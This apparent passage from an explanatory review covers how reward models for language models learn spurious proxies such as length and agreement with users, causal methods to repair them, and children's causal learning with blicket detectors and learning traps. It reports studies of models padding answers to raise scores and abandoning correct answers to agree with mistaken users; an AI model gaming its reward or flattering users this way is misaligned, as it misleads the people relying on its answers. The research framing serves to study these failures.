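Tien and colleagues then found that removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, helped greatly in Reacher but not in feeding, where the misused input was a real cause of the reward. Larger reward models did not reliably help. Noisy preferences made the robots perform much worse, even though the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. The itch-scratching robot kept failing even with more data, perfect preferences and no irrelevant inputs. It improved sharply only when the reward model received a direct signal that a scratch had occurred.

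In a robot feeding task, hiding information about the food from the reward model cut the success rate from 97% to 4%. A robot that lacked the same information but learned from the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time. A reward model for text has a similar problem when it can't check facts. If people always choose the correct answer, and the longer answer is correct in 70% of pairs, the best score the model can learn rates the longer answer 0.85 higher, however much data there is. This score predicts people's choices well, but a language model trained to raise it can do so by padding its answers, which doesn't make them correct.

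*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error "reward confusion" and compares it to the CoinRun agent's mistake. The confounding is similar, but here the reward itself is wrong, so a policy that learns to pad its answers shows reward misspecification rather than goal misgeneralization.

### What happened to length bias

Length was the first well-documented spurious proxy in language models. According to *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that length often outweighed everything else in a reward model's scores. Developers have since selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and some have overcorrected.

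*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models, four of them recent and near the top of the public rankings. The models scored incorrect answers to school mathematics problems against correct answers of about 170 words, and then against wordier versions of the same correct answers, at about 480 words. The oldest model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually scored it above the incorrect one when it was long. Several of the newer models scored the incorrect answer higher more often when the correct one was long.

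Other surface features also affect scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) considers the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and passages in bold type. Fein and colleagues found that the reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with an admission that the writer wasn't entirely sure.

### Agreeing with the user

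Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are false. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for its truthfulness.

The bias is still present in recent reward models. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions where each model had given the correct answer the highest score. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user, the models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The oldest model had the highest rate, but one of the recent ones reached 58%.

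Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how such a bias affects a language model trained on the scores. Their idealized version of training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favours high scores. If a model initially agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time, and agreeing answers all score 1 point more than corrections, training raises the rate to 40% with β = 1 and to 65% with β = 2. A model that starts at 1% reaches only about 3% with β = 1, so a model that already gives corrections a high probability has some protection.

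To see how common the bias towards agreement is, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each of many questions in which the user was mistaken. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where the scores favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

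But human approval is not the only source of the behaviour. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. When a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, they replied that they didn't think that was right and asked if it was sure. Models that had only been pretrained on text mostly kept their answers. The finished models gave up more than half of the answers they held loosely and 6% to 52% of those they held most firmly.

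Among the Tülu 3 models, the version trained only to imitate example answers was sycophantic most often, and later training on preferences reduced the sycophancy. Among the OLMo 2 models, sycophancy increased at every stage of training. Training on preferences can therefore either increase sycophancy or correct some of the sycophancy learned through imitation.

### Supplying the missing comparisons

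*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out conditions under which comparisons reveal the causes of people's preferences. One is that every combination of the relevant features can occur in the data. Another is that nothing unrecorded influences both the answers people see and the choices they make.

They tested the first condition on UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers for truthfulness and for following instructions, using artificial preferences that depended on both ratings. When the ratings were uncorrelated in training, the reward model was 64.5% accurate on test pairs in which they were negatively correlated. With a training correlation of 0.9, this fell to 57.8%. Accuracy on pairs like those in training fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would have missed most of the decline. In the full dataset, the correlation between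 the ratings is 0.63.

The second condition often fails because people write the questions whose answers they judge. In one well-known dataset, the people judging helpfulness made ordinary requests, while those judging harmlessness tried to provoke bad behaviour. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tried three reward model designs on this data, and all were less than 55% accurate at predicting how one group would judge answers to the other group's questions. Mixing the questions between the groups helped. So did a design that discourages the network from encoding which group a question came from, but that design requires knowing what each judge was looking for. They conclude that developers should deliberately vary the features of answers instead of relying on the comparisons users happen to provide.

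*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) automates this with a method called Crome. A language model first writes a rubric of the attributes that should determine quality, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these attributes while changing as little else as possible, and the reward model learns from the pair. Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question, where both are useless, and labels them as ties. These ties teach the reward model not to favor an answer just because it is longer or better formatted.

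On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, Crome raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model from 79.1% to 85.5%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, reached 83.5%. Crome's largest gain was on safety questions, from 69.3% to 84.1%. On the harder chat questions, it scored 65.8%, below RRM's 69.2%.

Crome has the advantage of not needing a list of misleading features, which could be very long. But it needs a language model that can name the right attributes and change them one at a time. Changing only one attribute is difficult, since making an answer clearer may also make it longer. Srivastava and colleagues assume in their theoretical analysis that such side effects don't occur, and in practice they rely on the tied pairs to compensate for them.

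*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also starts from what an answer should be judged on, but uses only one attribute, how well the answer fits the intent of the prompt. It estimates this fit and uses the estimate as an extra signal in training, which improved a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench by 3.6%.

### Removing a named feature

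The method of Wang and colleagues needs the opposite kind of knowledge. The designer names a misleading feature, such as length, and sorts the answers into bins according to it. Training then minimizes

preference loss + λ × (differences between the bins' score distributions),

where the preference loss measures how badly the scores predict people's choices and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One version compares all the answers in different bins, and a "conditional" version compares preferred answers only with each other and rejected answers only with each other.

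In their test of sycophancy, the preferred answer began with "Yes, you are right" 80% of the time. After ordinary training, the model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of the test questions. The conditional penalty reduced that share to 20%, and the other version reduced it to 63%. But the user suggested the correct answer in the template for these questions, so the experiment shows only that the penalty can remove a stock phrase. It doesn't show that the penalty makes a model contradict a mistaken user.

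The penalty can also remove useful information. If quality and length always rise together, a score unrelated to length must also be unrelated to quality. In Wang and colleagues' tests on classifying reviews as positive or negative, both versions greatly improved accuracy on restaurant reviews. On film reviews that didn't mention acting, the conditional version lowered accuracy from 76% to 55%, while the other version raised it to 90%.

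Fein and colleagues remove a feature from an already trained reward model. They compare the network's internal activity on wordy and concise answers, find the direction in which it differs on average, and subtract the component along that direction before the network computes its score. In the oldest model they tested, this cut the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. The method requires matched examples with and without the feature, and it didn't work for sycophancy. Reducing agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had other drawbacks.

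Even a successful correction to the reward may shift the problem elsewhere. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on a reward that penalized length. Its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), as intended, but the confidence it expressed rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. One likely reason for the higher confidence is that hedging takes up words, so the penalty discourages it.

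Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful repair from one that has shifted the problem to another feature. The outcome depends on the answers the language model writes after training on the repaired reward. For the same reason, Tien and colleagues' reward models were accurate but produced robots that performed badly. RewardBench is a fixed set of answers, so Crome's gains on it are limited evidence of a successful repair.

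Srivastava and colleagues also used Crome to choose the best of 32 newly written answers. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and an ordinary reward model's choice in 22%. This is better evidence of overall quality, but it doesn't show whether some other feature, such as overconfidence, increased. None of the 30 published repairs that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed was reported fully enough to settle this.

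### Why approval is harder than the coin

An agent that learns what causes its reward learns the intended goal in CoinRun, but it may not when the reward is human approval, because quality is only one cause of approval.

Suppose that being correct adds 1 to an answer's score with human judges, and that agreeing with the user adds 1.5. When the user is mistaken, an answer can't do both, so the agreeing answer leads by 0.5 and the judges choose it 62% of the time. A randomized experiment that varied correctness and agreement independently would recover the same values of 1 and 1.5. A reward model that learned these values would be right about what causes approval, but a language model trained on its scores would still learn to agree with mistaken users.

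More data and better causal inference would only make the estimate of 1.5 more precise. Shapira and colleagues therefore treat sycophancy as a property of people's preferences, not a failure to model those preferences. A model can also learn the judges' mistakes, and Friedl and colleagues prove that in that case the optimal policy is an evaluation simulator.

A reward model may score longer answers higher because the longer answers in its training data happened to be better, or because people like long answers. Researchers could test this by padding some answers without improving them and asking people to choose again. If people still preferred the longer ones, someone would have to decide whether the reward should reflect that preference.

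Causal repairs all depend on a designer's decision about what counts as quality. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the true reward depends only on the attributes in the rubric. Wang and colleagues choose which features to penalize, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the "true" causality their model learns is what its user believes to be true. These methods can apply a designer's view of quality, but they can't derive it from the approval data.

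Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a mistaken user. They derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement, which is 0.5 in the example above. The penalty is easy to calculate, but applying it requires knowing when the user is mistaken. This is feasible for questions with known answers. For questions that the judges themselves get wrong, someone must already know the correct answer, which the judges' approval was supposed to provide.

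Changing who rates the answers might also help. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the people who ask the questions also rate the answers, because they bring the same misconceptions to both tasks. Researchers could test this by giving the answers to different raters, without having to identify the mistakes in advance.

### Does the model already know what is wanted?

An optimistic reply is that a language model already has concepts such as truth and good advice from its training text, so training on approval may only need to select one of them. "Give the correct answer" might also be simpler to learn than a detailed model of what raters like.

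Yao and colleagues provide some support for the first part of this reply. Pretrained models already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training seems to build on existing concepts, since it changed the size of such differences but almost never their direction. However, the pretrained models also responded to a cruder cue, as mentioning an answer without endorsing it had at least half as much effect as the professor's claim. Pretraining thus supplies possible proxies as well as a concept of who is reliable.

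Having the right concept also doesn't ensure that training will reinforce it. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested could identify the correct answer to every question in the sycophancy test, yet often scored the user's wrong answer higher. Later training made Yao and colleagues' models hold their answers more firmly, but OLMo 2 still abandoned even its most firmly held correct answers every time a user proposed a different one.

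Prior knowledge probably helps where people's approval mostly tracks the truth. The reward models in Shapira and colleagues' study favoured correction on most questions, and on those questions stronger selection made the answers less sycophantic. Prior knowledge helps much less where people reliably approve of something other than the truth.

Training details also matter. Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers when the user proposed a different one, fewer than its pretrained version did. Yao and colleagues could not tell which part of its training caused the difference. Their main comparisons used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered without reasoning first, so larger models that check their answers may behave differently.

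## How do children work out what causes what?

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar advise developers to separate possible causes by varying them deliberately. Preschool children sometimes do the same with toys, without being told to. Psychologists have built toys to study how children do this and where they go wrong.

### The blicket detector

The best known of these toys is the blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects are placed on it. *A theory of causal learning in children* (Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues, 2004) describes a series of experiments with it. The experimenter tells the child that blickets make the machine go, puts blocks on the box and asks which ones are blickets. A hidden assistant actually controls the box, so the experimenter can show the child any pattern of evidence. The child can't tell which blocks are blickets by looking at them, and has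 to work it out from the trials.

One experiment uses blocks and a box that lights up to test whether 3- and 4-year-olds can tell a cause from something that merely occurs with it. In the one-cause task, block B is on the box two of the times it lights up, but only together with block A. If we know whether A is on the box, also knowing about B doesn't help predict whether the box lights up. Ruling out B as a cause for this reason is called screening off. In the two-cause task, B lights the box by itself.

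| | Trials | Children who called A a blicket | Children who called B a blicket |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One cause** | A alone lights the box; B alone does not; A and B together light it twice | 96% | 41% |
| **Two causes** | A alone lights the box three times; B alone fails once, then lights it twice | 97% | 81.5% |

In both tasks the box lit up on all three trials with A and two of the three with B, so a child who only counted how often it lit up with each block would have given the same answers in both. The 41% may be partly due to young children's habit of saying yes. When 30-month-olds had to pick one block, 78% chose A in the one-cause task and 47% in the two-cause task.

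The trial with B alone is a distinguishing case. CoinRun's training levels are all like the trials with both blocks on the box.

A child might pass this test by associating the word "blicket" with the light, without understanding that the block turns the light on. Gopnik and colleagues therefore showed children that block B did nothing and that block A lit the box, then put B next to A while the light stayed on. They asked, "Can you make it stop?" The children had never seen anyone stop the box by taking a block away, but 75% of them removed A and left B. When B had also lit the box by itself, children most often removed both.

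### Evidence about an absent block

In another experiment, 3- and 4-year-olds learned that about half of all blocks were blickets, then saw blocks A and B light the box together twice. Some of them next saw A fail to light the box alone, and all of these children said that B was a blicket. Others saw A light it alone, and only 31% of them said that B was a blicket. The final trial changed what the children believed about B even though it didn't involve B, an effect called backward blocking.

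Bayes' rule gives a similar pattern. Suppose each block has an even chance of being a blicket and one blicket is enough to light the box. After the two joint trials, three possibilities are equally likely: only A is a blicket, only B is, or both are. The chance that B is a blicket is therefore two thirds. If A then fails to light the box alone, B must be the blicket. If A lights it alone, "only A" and "both" remain, and the chance for B falls back to one half. The children's 31% is lower, although the youngest answered yes half the time.

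The Rescorla-Wagner rule, a standard model of how animals learn associations, predicts something else. It gives each object a strength V, and after each trial it changes the strength of every object that was present by

rate × (outcome − sum of the strengths present),

where the outcome is 1 if the box lights up and 0 if it doesn't. At a rate of 0.3, the two joint trials bring A and B to 0.42 each. The last trial raises A to 0.59 or lowers it to 0.29, but B stays at 0.42 either way because it was absent.

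The rule would also separate the two cases if the same trials were repeated many times, as they are when a network trains on a fixed dataset. When A works alone, only a strength of 1 for A and 0 for B predicts every trial correctly, and when A fails alone, the values are reversed. The children, however, needed only one pass through the evidence. Gopnik and colleagues add that a modified version of the rule can produce backward blocking, and that rats show something like it.

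### A map of causes

Gopnik and colleagues propose that children build a "causal map", which works like the causal graphs statisticians draw. They compare it to an animal's mental map of a maze. An animal that knows only which turns have led to food gets lost if it starts somewhere new, but one with a map can plan a route it has never taken. Similarly, a child with a causal map can think of an action nobody has demonstrated, such as removing A to stop the music.

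A learner needs assumptions to get from observations to a causal map. One is that once the direct causes of an event are known, the event is independent of everything except its own effects. Another is that when two things look independent, this isn't because causal links happen to cancel out exactly. Gopnik and colleagues claim that children's unconscious inferences agree with these principles, much as the visual system's judgements of depth agree with geometry. They don't suppose that children know the principles or picture graphs.

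In *Preschool children learn about causal structure from conditional interventions*, Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour (2007) gave children a harder problem, in which the child doesn't know beforehand which event is the cause. A switch makes two interlocking gears spin together. Gear A might push gear B, B might push A, each might turn by itself, or neither might turn without the other. The experimenter takes A off and flips the switch, then puts A back, takes B off and flips the switch again. If B stays still without A, but A spins without B, then A pushes B.

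In this experiment, 54 preschoolers watched such demonstrations and chose from three pictures of how the toy might work. Between 55% and 60% were right on both trials, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Another 16 children saw the gears do the same things but couldn't see the switch, so a gear might have been still only because the toy was off. These children chose at random, as expected if they were relying on the interventions and not on which gear moved.

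### Play as experiment

In these studies an adult chose the trials. *Serious fun* (Schulz and Bonawitz, 2007) looked at what children do when they have a toy to themselves. The experimenter showed 64 preschoolers, aged 57 months on average, a red box with two levers. In one group, the child and the experimenter each pressed a lever on the count of three, and a duck and a straw puppet popped up together. They did this three times, always pressing both levers at once, so the child couldn't tell which lever moved which puppet. Three other groups also saw each lever work separately. The experimenter then set out the red box beside a new yellow one and left the child to play for a minute.

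Children usually prefer a new toy. Of the three groups that had seen the levers work separately, two played longer with the new yellow box, and the third divided its time about evenly between the boxes. The children with confounded evidence played longer with the familiar red box, and 12 of the 16 moved each lever by itself at some point, which was enough to show how the box worked.

Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011) point out in *Where science starts* that a child who fiddles with a puzzling toy at random may also happen to move each lever separately. They therefore looked for an action that children would rarely perform just for fun. They showed 60 preschoolers, aged 54 months on average, four beads on a machine like the blicket detector. For 20 children every bead lit the machine, and for the other 40 only two did. All the children then saw two new pairs of beads light the machine, one pair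 that could be pulled apart and one that was glued together.

Of the 40 children who knew that some beads didn't work, 19 pulled the loose pair apart and tried each bead alone, compared with 1 of the other 20. The groups' play was otherwise about equally varied, so uncertainty hadn't simply made the children more active.

In a second experiment, 40 children received only a glued pair. Of the 20 who had reason to be unsure, 9 stood the pair on end so that one bead touched the machine, then turned it over to try the other. Again, only 1 of the other 20 children did this. Cook and colleagues hadn't thought of this method until they saw children use it in a pilot study.

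They measure the value of a test by its expected information gain, which is the average amount by which its result reduces uncertainty:

gain = H(before) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result),

where H is the uncertainty in bits. If half of all beads work, a pair that lights the machine leaves three equally likely possibilities, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty. Putting the whole pair on again gains nothing. Trying one bead alone gains 0.92 bits. If 95% of beads work, the same test gains only 0.28 bits, because the child can already guess the result. The children's choices followed this pattern roughly, though about half of those with something to learn never ran the test.

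Nobody rewarded the children for testing the beads. In *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations*, Edwards, Rottman and colleagues (2014) gave monkeys a blicket detector that released a grape as well as producing lights and sounds. The monkeys learned which objects worked and distinguished the one-cause pattern from the two-cause pattern. When the detector stopped releasing grapes but kept producing lights and sounds, the monkeys generally stopped trying new objects, even though learning which ones worked could have earned them grapes later. Edwards and colleagues suggest that monkeys differ from people partly in motivation, because monkeys learn about causes to get a reward and not for the sake of learning.

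Children can produce good evidence through play and still draw the wrong conclusion. Schulz and colleagues let 40 children play with the gear toy alone or in pairs. Six of the 12 children who played alone tried each gear separately, as did 22 of the 28 who played in pairs. Of the 18 who did this with a toy in which one gear pushed the other, only 7 chose the right picture afterwards. Ten decided that each gear turned by itself, perhaps because the gears looked identical.

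### Doing and watching

When children act themselves, they have some assurance that nothing else changed at the same moment. Kushnir and Gopnik (2005), in *Young children infer causal strength from probabilities and interventions*, tested how much weight children give to this assurance. They showed nineteen 4-year-olds two blocks. Block A lit the detector on two of three trials, and block B on one of three. When the experimenter carried out all the trials, 63% of the children picked A as the better block. When the children carried out the last trial with each block themselves, and only B worked for them, 21% picked A.

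In a second experiment, with 36 children aged about 4 and 6, only 33% favoured A after B had worked for them. But 69% favoured A when, just as the child put B down, the experimenter openly flipped a switch that also lit the box. The children evidently gave their own action less weight when they could see that it was confounded. Still, if the experimenter's trials were as sound as their own, their usual preference for their own results led them to neglect two thirds of the evidence.

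The evidence that acting makes children better learners is less clear. *The Importance of Discovery in Children's Causal Learning from Interventions* (Sobel and Sommerville, 2010) found that 4-year-olds learned a causal structure more accurately if they acted before watching the experimenter. Those who watched first and then acted did about as well as those who only watched. *Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure* (2016) reports no overall advantage for children who chose and carried out the interventions themselves, although those who chose more informative interventions were more often right.

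Toddlers can have trouble acting on the predictions they learn. *Mind the Gap* (Muentener, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2012) reports that they readily learn that one event predicts another, but try to use the first to produce the second only in a few cases, such as when a person started the sequence or an adult described it in causal language. In *Giving the Giggles* (Muentener, Friel and Schulz, 2012), 2-year-olds failed to make this step when the outcome was physical but succeeded when it was psychological. A 2-year-old can thus know that a block predicts a light, P(light | block), without trying to use the block to produce the light, do(block).

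### School-age failures

Science lessons teach the control-of-variables strategy, which is to change one factor and hold the others constant. Children often change several at once. Moeller, Sodian and Sobel (2022), in *Developmental Trajectories in Diagnostic Reasoning*, cite findings that children don't use the strategy spontaneously until about the fourth grade, and that some still struggle with it in middle school.

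Their own study of 57 children aged 3 to 6 separates two skills that the strategy seems to require. To test whether children recognize confounded evidence, they placed four glued-together bricks on a box, which lit up, and asked the children whether they could know which bricks had made it light up. The children said they couldn't know on 39% of trials, and on 22% they could also explain why.

To test whether children can choose a good experiment, Moeller and colleagues showed them that a stick made of two bricks, X and Y, lit the box. To find out whether X worked, the children could test either a stick that kept Y and replaced X or one that replaced both. If the box stays dark with Y and a new brick, Y doesn't work, so X must. If it stays dark with two new bricks, the child learns nothing about X. The children chose the informative stick 66% of the time. With three bricks and three options,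 they did so 43% of the time, not clearly better than the 33% expected from guessing.

Success on one task didn't predict success on the other. Some children could see that evidence was confounded but not choose a test to resolve it, and others chose the right test without seeing why they needed one. Children who had picked the useless test were as likely as the rest to say that X worked. The younger children did better than the older ones on the two-brick choice, perhaps because they picked the stick that looked more like the original.

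These results are compatible with the bead experiments. A child can respond to uncertainty in play without being able to describe it, and Cook and colleagues never claimed that preschoolers understand experimental design. But Sobel, Benton and colleagues (2022) note in *The Influence of Children's First Action When Learning Causal Structure* that even in play, children's exploration doesn't always produce usable data.

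Children also like tests that make things happen. In *Children's causal interventions combine discrimination and confirmation* (2018), 39 children aged 5 to 7 could intervene once on a three-part system to decide which of two causal structures it had. Their choices fitted a mixture of informative tests and "positive tests", which check for the effects a hypothesis predicts. Suppose that A either causes B and C separately, or causes B, which then causes C. Switching on A is a positive test of both hypotheses, but all three parts light up whichever is true. Switching on B lights up fewer parts but settles the question, because C lights up only if B causes it.

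### When several changes are better than one

In *Children's failure to control variables may reflect adaptive decision-making*, Bramley, Jones and colleagues (2022) argue that changing several things at once is often sensible. For example, if a gardener has a sick plant and many possible cures, most of them probably useless, it makes sense to try several together and narrow them down only if the plant recovers.

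In one experiment, 104 children aged 7 to 13 tested a box with six switches. Some children heard that only one switch worked, and others that only one was broken. A single working switch was enough to turn on the lights. Each test cost a token, and children who found the right switch could exchange their leftover tokens for money.

If only one of the six switches works, the best plan is to turn on three and keep halving the possibilities. This takes 2.67 tests on average, compared with 3.33 for trying the switches one by one. If only one is broken, turning on several always lights the box, so the child learns nothing from it and has to test them one at a time.

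The children adapted their testing somewhat to the problem. On their first test, 50% turned on several switches when only one worked, and 29% did so when only one was broken. But 39% of the older children began with several even when one was broken. The younger children had more trouble using the results. When only one switch worked, all 15 older children who consistently tested several at a time found it, but only 2 of the 6 younger children who did so found it.

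Bramley and colleagues conclude that children may fail in school experiments because their default strategy suits a world where most things don't affect most others. Classroom tasks, by contrast, tend to include only factors adults already know matter. Holding everything else constant can also mislead, since someone who tests fertilizer on an unwatered plant will conclude that fertilizer does nothing.

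This probably explains some of the failures, but it can't explain why a child would claim to know which of four glued bricks works. Children's beliefs about what kind of rule to expect, such as whether one cause is enough, are themselves partly learned.

### Copying needless actions

Children also copy actions that plainly do nothing, a habit called over-imitation. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* recounts that researchers first saw it in 3- and 4-year-olds who watched someone get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box and then copied even the useless steps. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans leave out steps they recognize as irrelevant.

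People also copy needless actions outside the laboratory. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, the participants didn't know they were in an experiment. Of 100 people who saw a demonstration, 84 copied at least some of its needless actions, while 18 of 121 who hadn't seen it did anything similar. Adults copied as much as children did.

One explanation, which *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* calls the causal confusion account, is that children copy needless actions because they mistake them for causes. They would then resemble de Haan and colleagues' imitation learner, which braked when the brake light was on. But if this is right, children should copy these actions less as they come to understand the task.

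By contrast, *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014) found that over-imitation increased with age among 94 children aged 5 to 8. The study used familiar objects that required little causal reasoning. The older children also copied a live demonstrator more than one on video. This suggests that they wanted to do things the way other people do, as well as get the result. That wish helps children learn customs and rituals, which, as *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* points out, are hard to acquire by practising alone.

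An over-imitating child may therefore have correct beliefs about the box and an additional goal. The behaviour alone doesn't show whether the child has an additional goal or a false belief, and the same is true of an agent that runs past the coin.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Except in the studies of over-imitation, the child's goal in these experiments is quite clear. The experimenter says that blickets make the machine go and asks the child to find one, or to start or stop the machine. In free play, the child chooses their own question. A child who wrongly picks B has misjudged the cause and can correct the mistake after one more trial.

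Reward training has to produce the aim itself, whereas a sticker works as a reward for a child because the child already wants it. The CoinRun network has no prior aim of getting points against which it could check its behaviour. The children are more like Dasgupta and colleagues' agents, which already had something to maximise and only had to learn how. The children's success shows that a learner with an aim can find what causes the thing it wants from very little data, but it doesn't show how a learner comes to have the right aim.

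Children also use assumptions about which causes are plausible. In *Inferring Unseen Causes*, Civelek, Call and Seed (2020) dropped a ball containing a sticker into an opaque forked tube and asked children aged 3 to 6 to guess which of two cups it had landed in. Some children heard a metallic or wooden sound after the drop, as if the ball had made it, and others heard the sound before the drop. In both cases, the sound always indicated the correct cup. Yet 4-year-olds found the ball 62% of the time when the sound came after the drop and 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when it came before. The advantage was modest, and for 5-year-olds the figures were 55% and 48%.

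Toddlers seem to assume that when a light comes on by itself, something they can't see caused it, according to *Toddlers infer unobserved causes for spontaneous events*. The CoinRun network started training without this assumption.

Adults help too. In a simpler task with shaken boxes, the 3-year-olds in Civelek and colleagues' study scored 54%, close to guessing, but 67% when the experimenter used causal language. Adults also built the toys, with levers that move separately and beads that a child can pull apart or stand on end, whereas the agent in CoinRun had no similar help.

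A closer comparison would have to use reward to give children a new aim. An experimenter could reward children with stickers for putting away red square blocks, then stop the stickers and see whether the children kept putting away red blocks, square blocks or none.

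## Does exploring more keep a learner from settling on a proxy?

Suppose a forager finds mushrooms with red or brown caps, some spotted and some plain. Only the ones that are both red and spotted make people ill. She eats a red spotted one and falls ill, then eats a brown plain one and a brown spotted one and feels fine. "Red mushrooms are bad" fits all three meals, so from then on she eats only brown ones. Her rule fits every later meal too, so she never finds out that red plain mushrooms are good to eat.

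In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) define a learning trap as a false belief that survives extensive experience. They studied traps caused by selective attention, where a learner focuses on one feature that seems to matter and neglects the others. People in their experiments reliably fell into the trap, even when the experimenters tried measures that should have helped. Liu and colleagues (2025) add that trapped learners often fail to notice when the rewards later change.

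Redness is a proxy for danger in this example. The forager could discover the mistake by eating a red plain mushroom, whereas the CoinRun agent can't move the coin. But she expects eating one to make her ill. Suppose a good mushroom gains her 1 point, a bad one loses her 2, and four red plain ones are left. If she tries one, she will gain 4 points if they are good, because she will then eat the rest, and lose 2 if they are bad. Trying one is therefore worthwhile if the chance that they are good is above one third. If only one is left, the chance must be above two thirds.

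### Children and adults in the same trap

In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) turned a version of the trap into a game that a 4-year-old could play. It used 16 yellow blocks with stripes or spots in black or white. Three of the four kinds were "zaffs", which made a machine show a happy face. The fourth kind, for example the blocks with white stripes, made it show a sad face. Players started with four stars or stickers and saw the blocks one at a time. They earned one more for putting a zaff on the machine and lost two for putting on a non-zaff. They could also put the block away without losing anything, but then they didn't find out whether it was a zaff.

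In the first study, 10% of 42 adults learned the correct rule, while 69% followed a rule based on colour alone or pattern alone. The adults tried 59% of the zaffs and finished with 9.6 stars on average. Following the correct rule perfectly would have earned 16 stars, and following a one-feature rule perfectly would have earned 12.

The second study tested 64 children aged 4 to 7, who tried 84% of the zaffs. Of these children, 70% learned the correct rule, but Liquin and Gopnik had excluded 31 others whose answers contradicted what they had seen. The third study therefore treated 64 new children and 45 adults alike. Players also guessed whether each of the first four blocks was a zaff before they saw the result.

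| | Ages 4–5 | Ages 6–7 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zaffs tried** | 89% | 77% | 70% |
| **Estimated chance of trying a block they guessed was a non-zaff** | 75.7% | 28.5% | 6.3% |
| **Average stickers or stars at the end** | 8.75 | 10.53 | 11.16 |

The younger children had about ten times the adults' odds of learning the correct rule instead of a one-feature rule, and the older children had about three times the adults' odds. The youngest gave up about 2.4 stickers in the process. The children were more willing than the adults to try a block they expected to be bad. They weren't simply more optimistic, since children and adults made similar guesses about the blocks.

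That can be a sensible choice early in the game. A player who guesses "non-zaff" may still think there is a 40% chance of a zaff. With four blocks of that kind to come, a test is worthwhile if that chance is above one third.

At every age, players who tried more blocks were more likely to learn the correct rule, and once Liquin and Gopnik accounted for this, age made no clear difference. Trying more blocks helped only if they were distinguishing cases, the two kinds of zaff that shared either a colour or a pattern with the non-zaff.

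In the fourth study, Liquin and Gopnik chose which blocks 64 children aged 4 and 5 and 70 adults saw on the machine. Some participants saw all four kinds of block, as children typically would. Others saw only three, as adults typically would, and the missing kind was a zaff that shared one feature with the non-zaff. The correct rule was learned by 59% of the children and 43% of the adults who saw all four kinds, compared with 16% of the children and 6% of the adults who saw three.

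The evidence that players gathered therefore seems to explain most of the difference between the age groups. The players who saw three kinds had evidence that fitted both the correct rule and a simpler one, so they hadn't reasoned badly. Both age groups mostly chose the simpler rule, much as a network's inductive bias can favour a proxy.

Liquin and Gopnik then told the players a rule that fitted what they had seen and let them choose for four more blocks. The children still put 57% of the non-zaffs on the machine, compared with 7% for the adults. Since the children had already been told the rule, they can't have been doing this only to learn it. Liquin and Gopnik suggest that children may enjoy making the machine respond, which could make up for some of the lost stickers.

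### Beliefs about the kind of rule

The forager is more likely to make her mistake if she expects a single feature to decide whether a mushroom is bad. That expectation is a causal overhypothesis, a belief about what form a causal rule will take. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of trying to turn on the light in an unfamiliar apartment. Someone who expects a switch on the wall will soon find it, while someone without that expectation might try knocking on the wall or shuffling on the carpet.

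The blicket detector, the box that lights up for some objects, can follow a disjunctive rule, where one blicket is enough to light it, or a conjunctive rule, where it needs two blickets together. Suppose object A doesn't light the box alone, but A and B light it together. If the rule is disjunctive, B is a blicket and A isn't, but if it is conjunctive, both are. A learner who considers only disjunctive rules will wrongly conclude that A isn't a blicket when the rule is conjunctive, however carefully she reasons.

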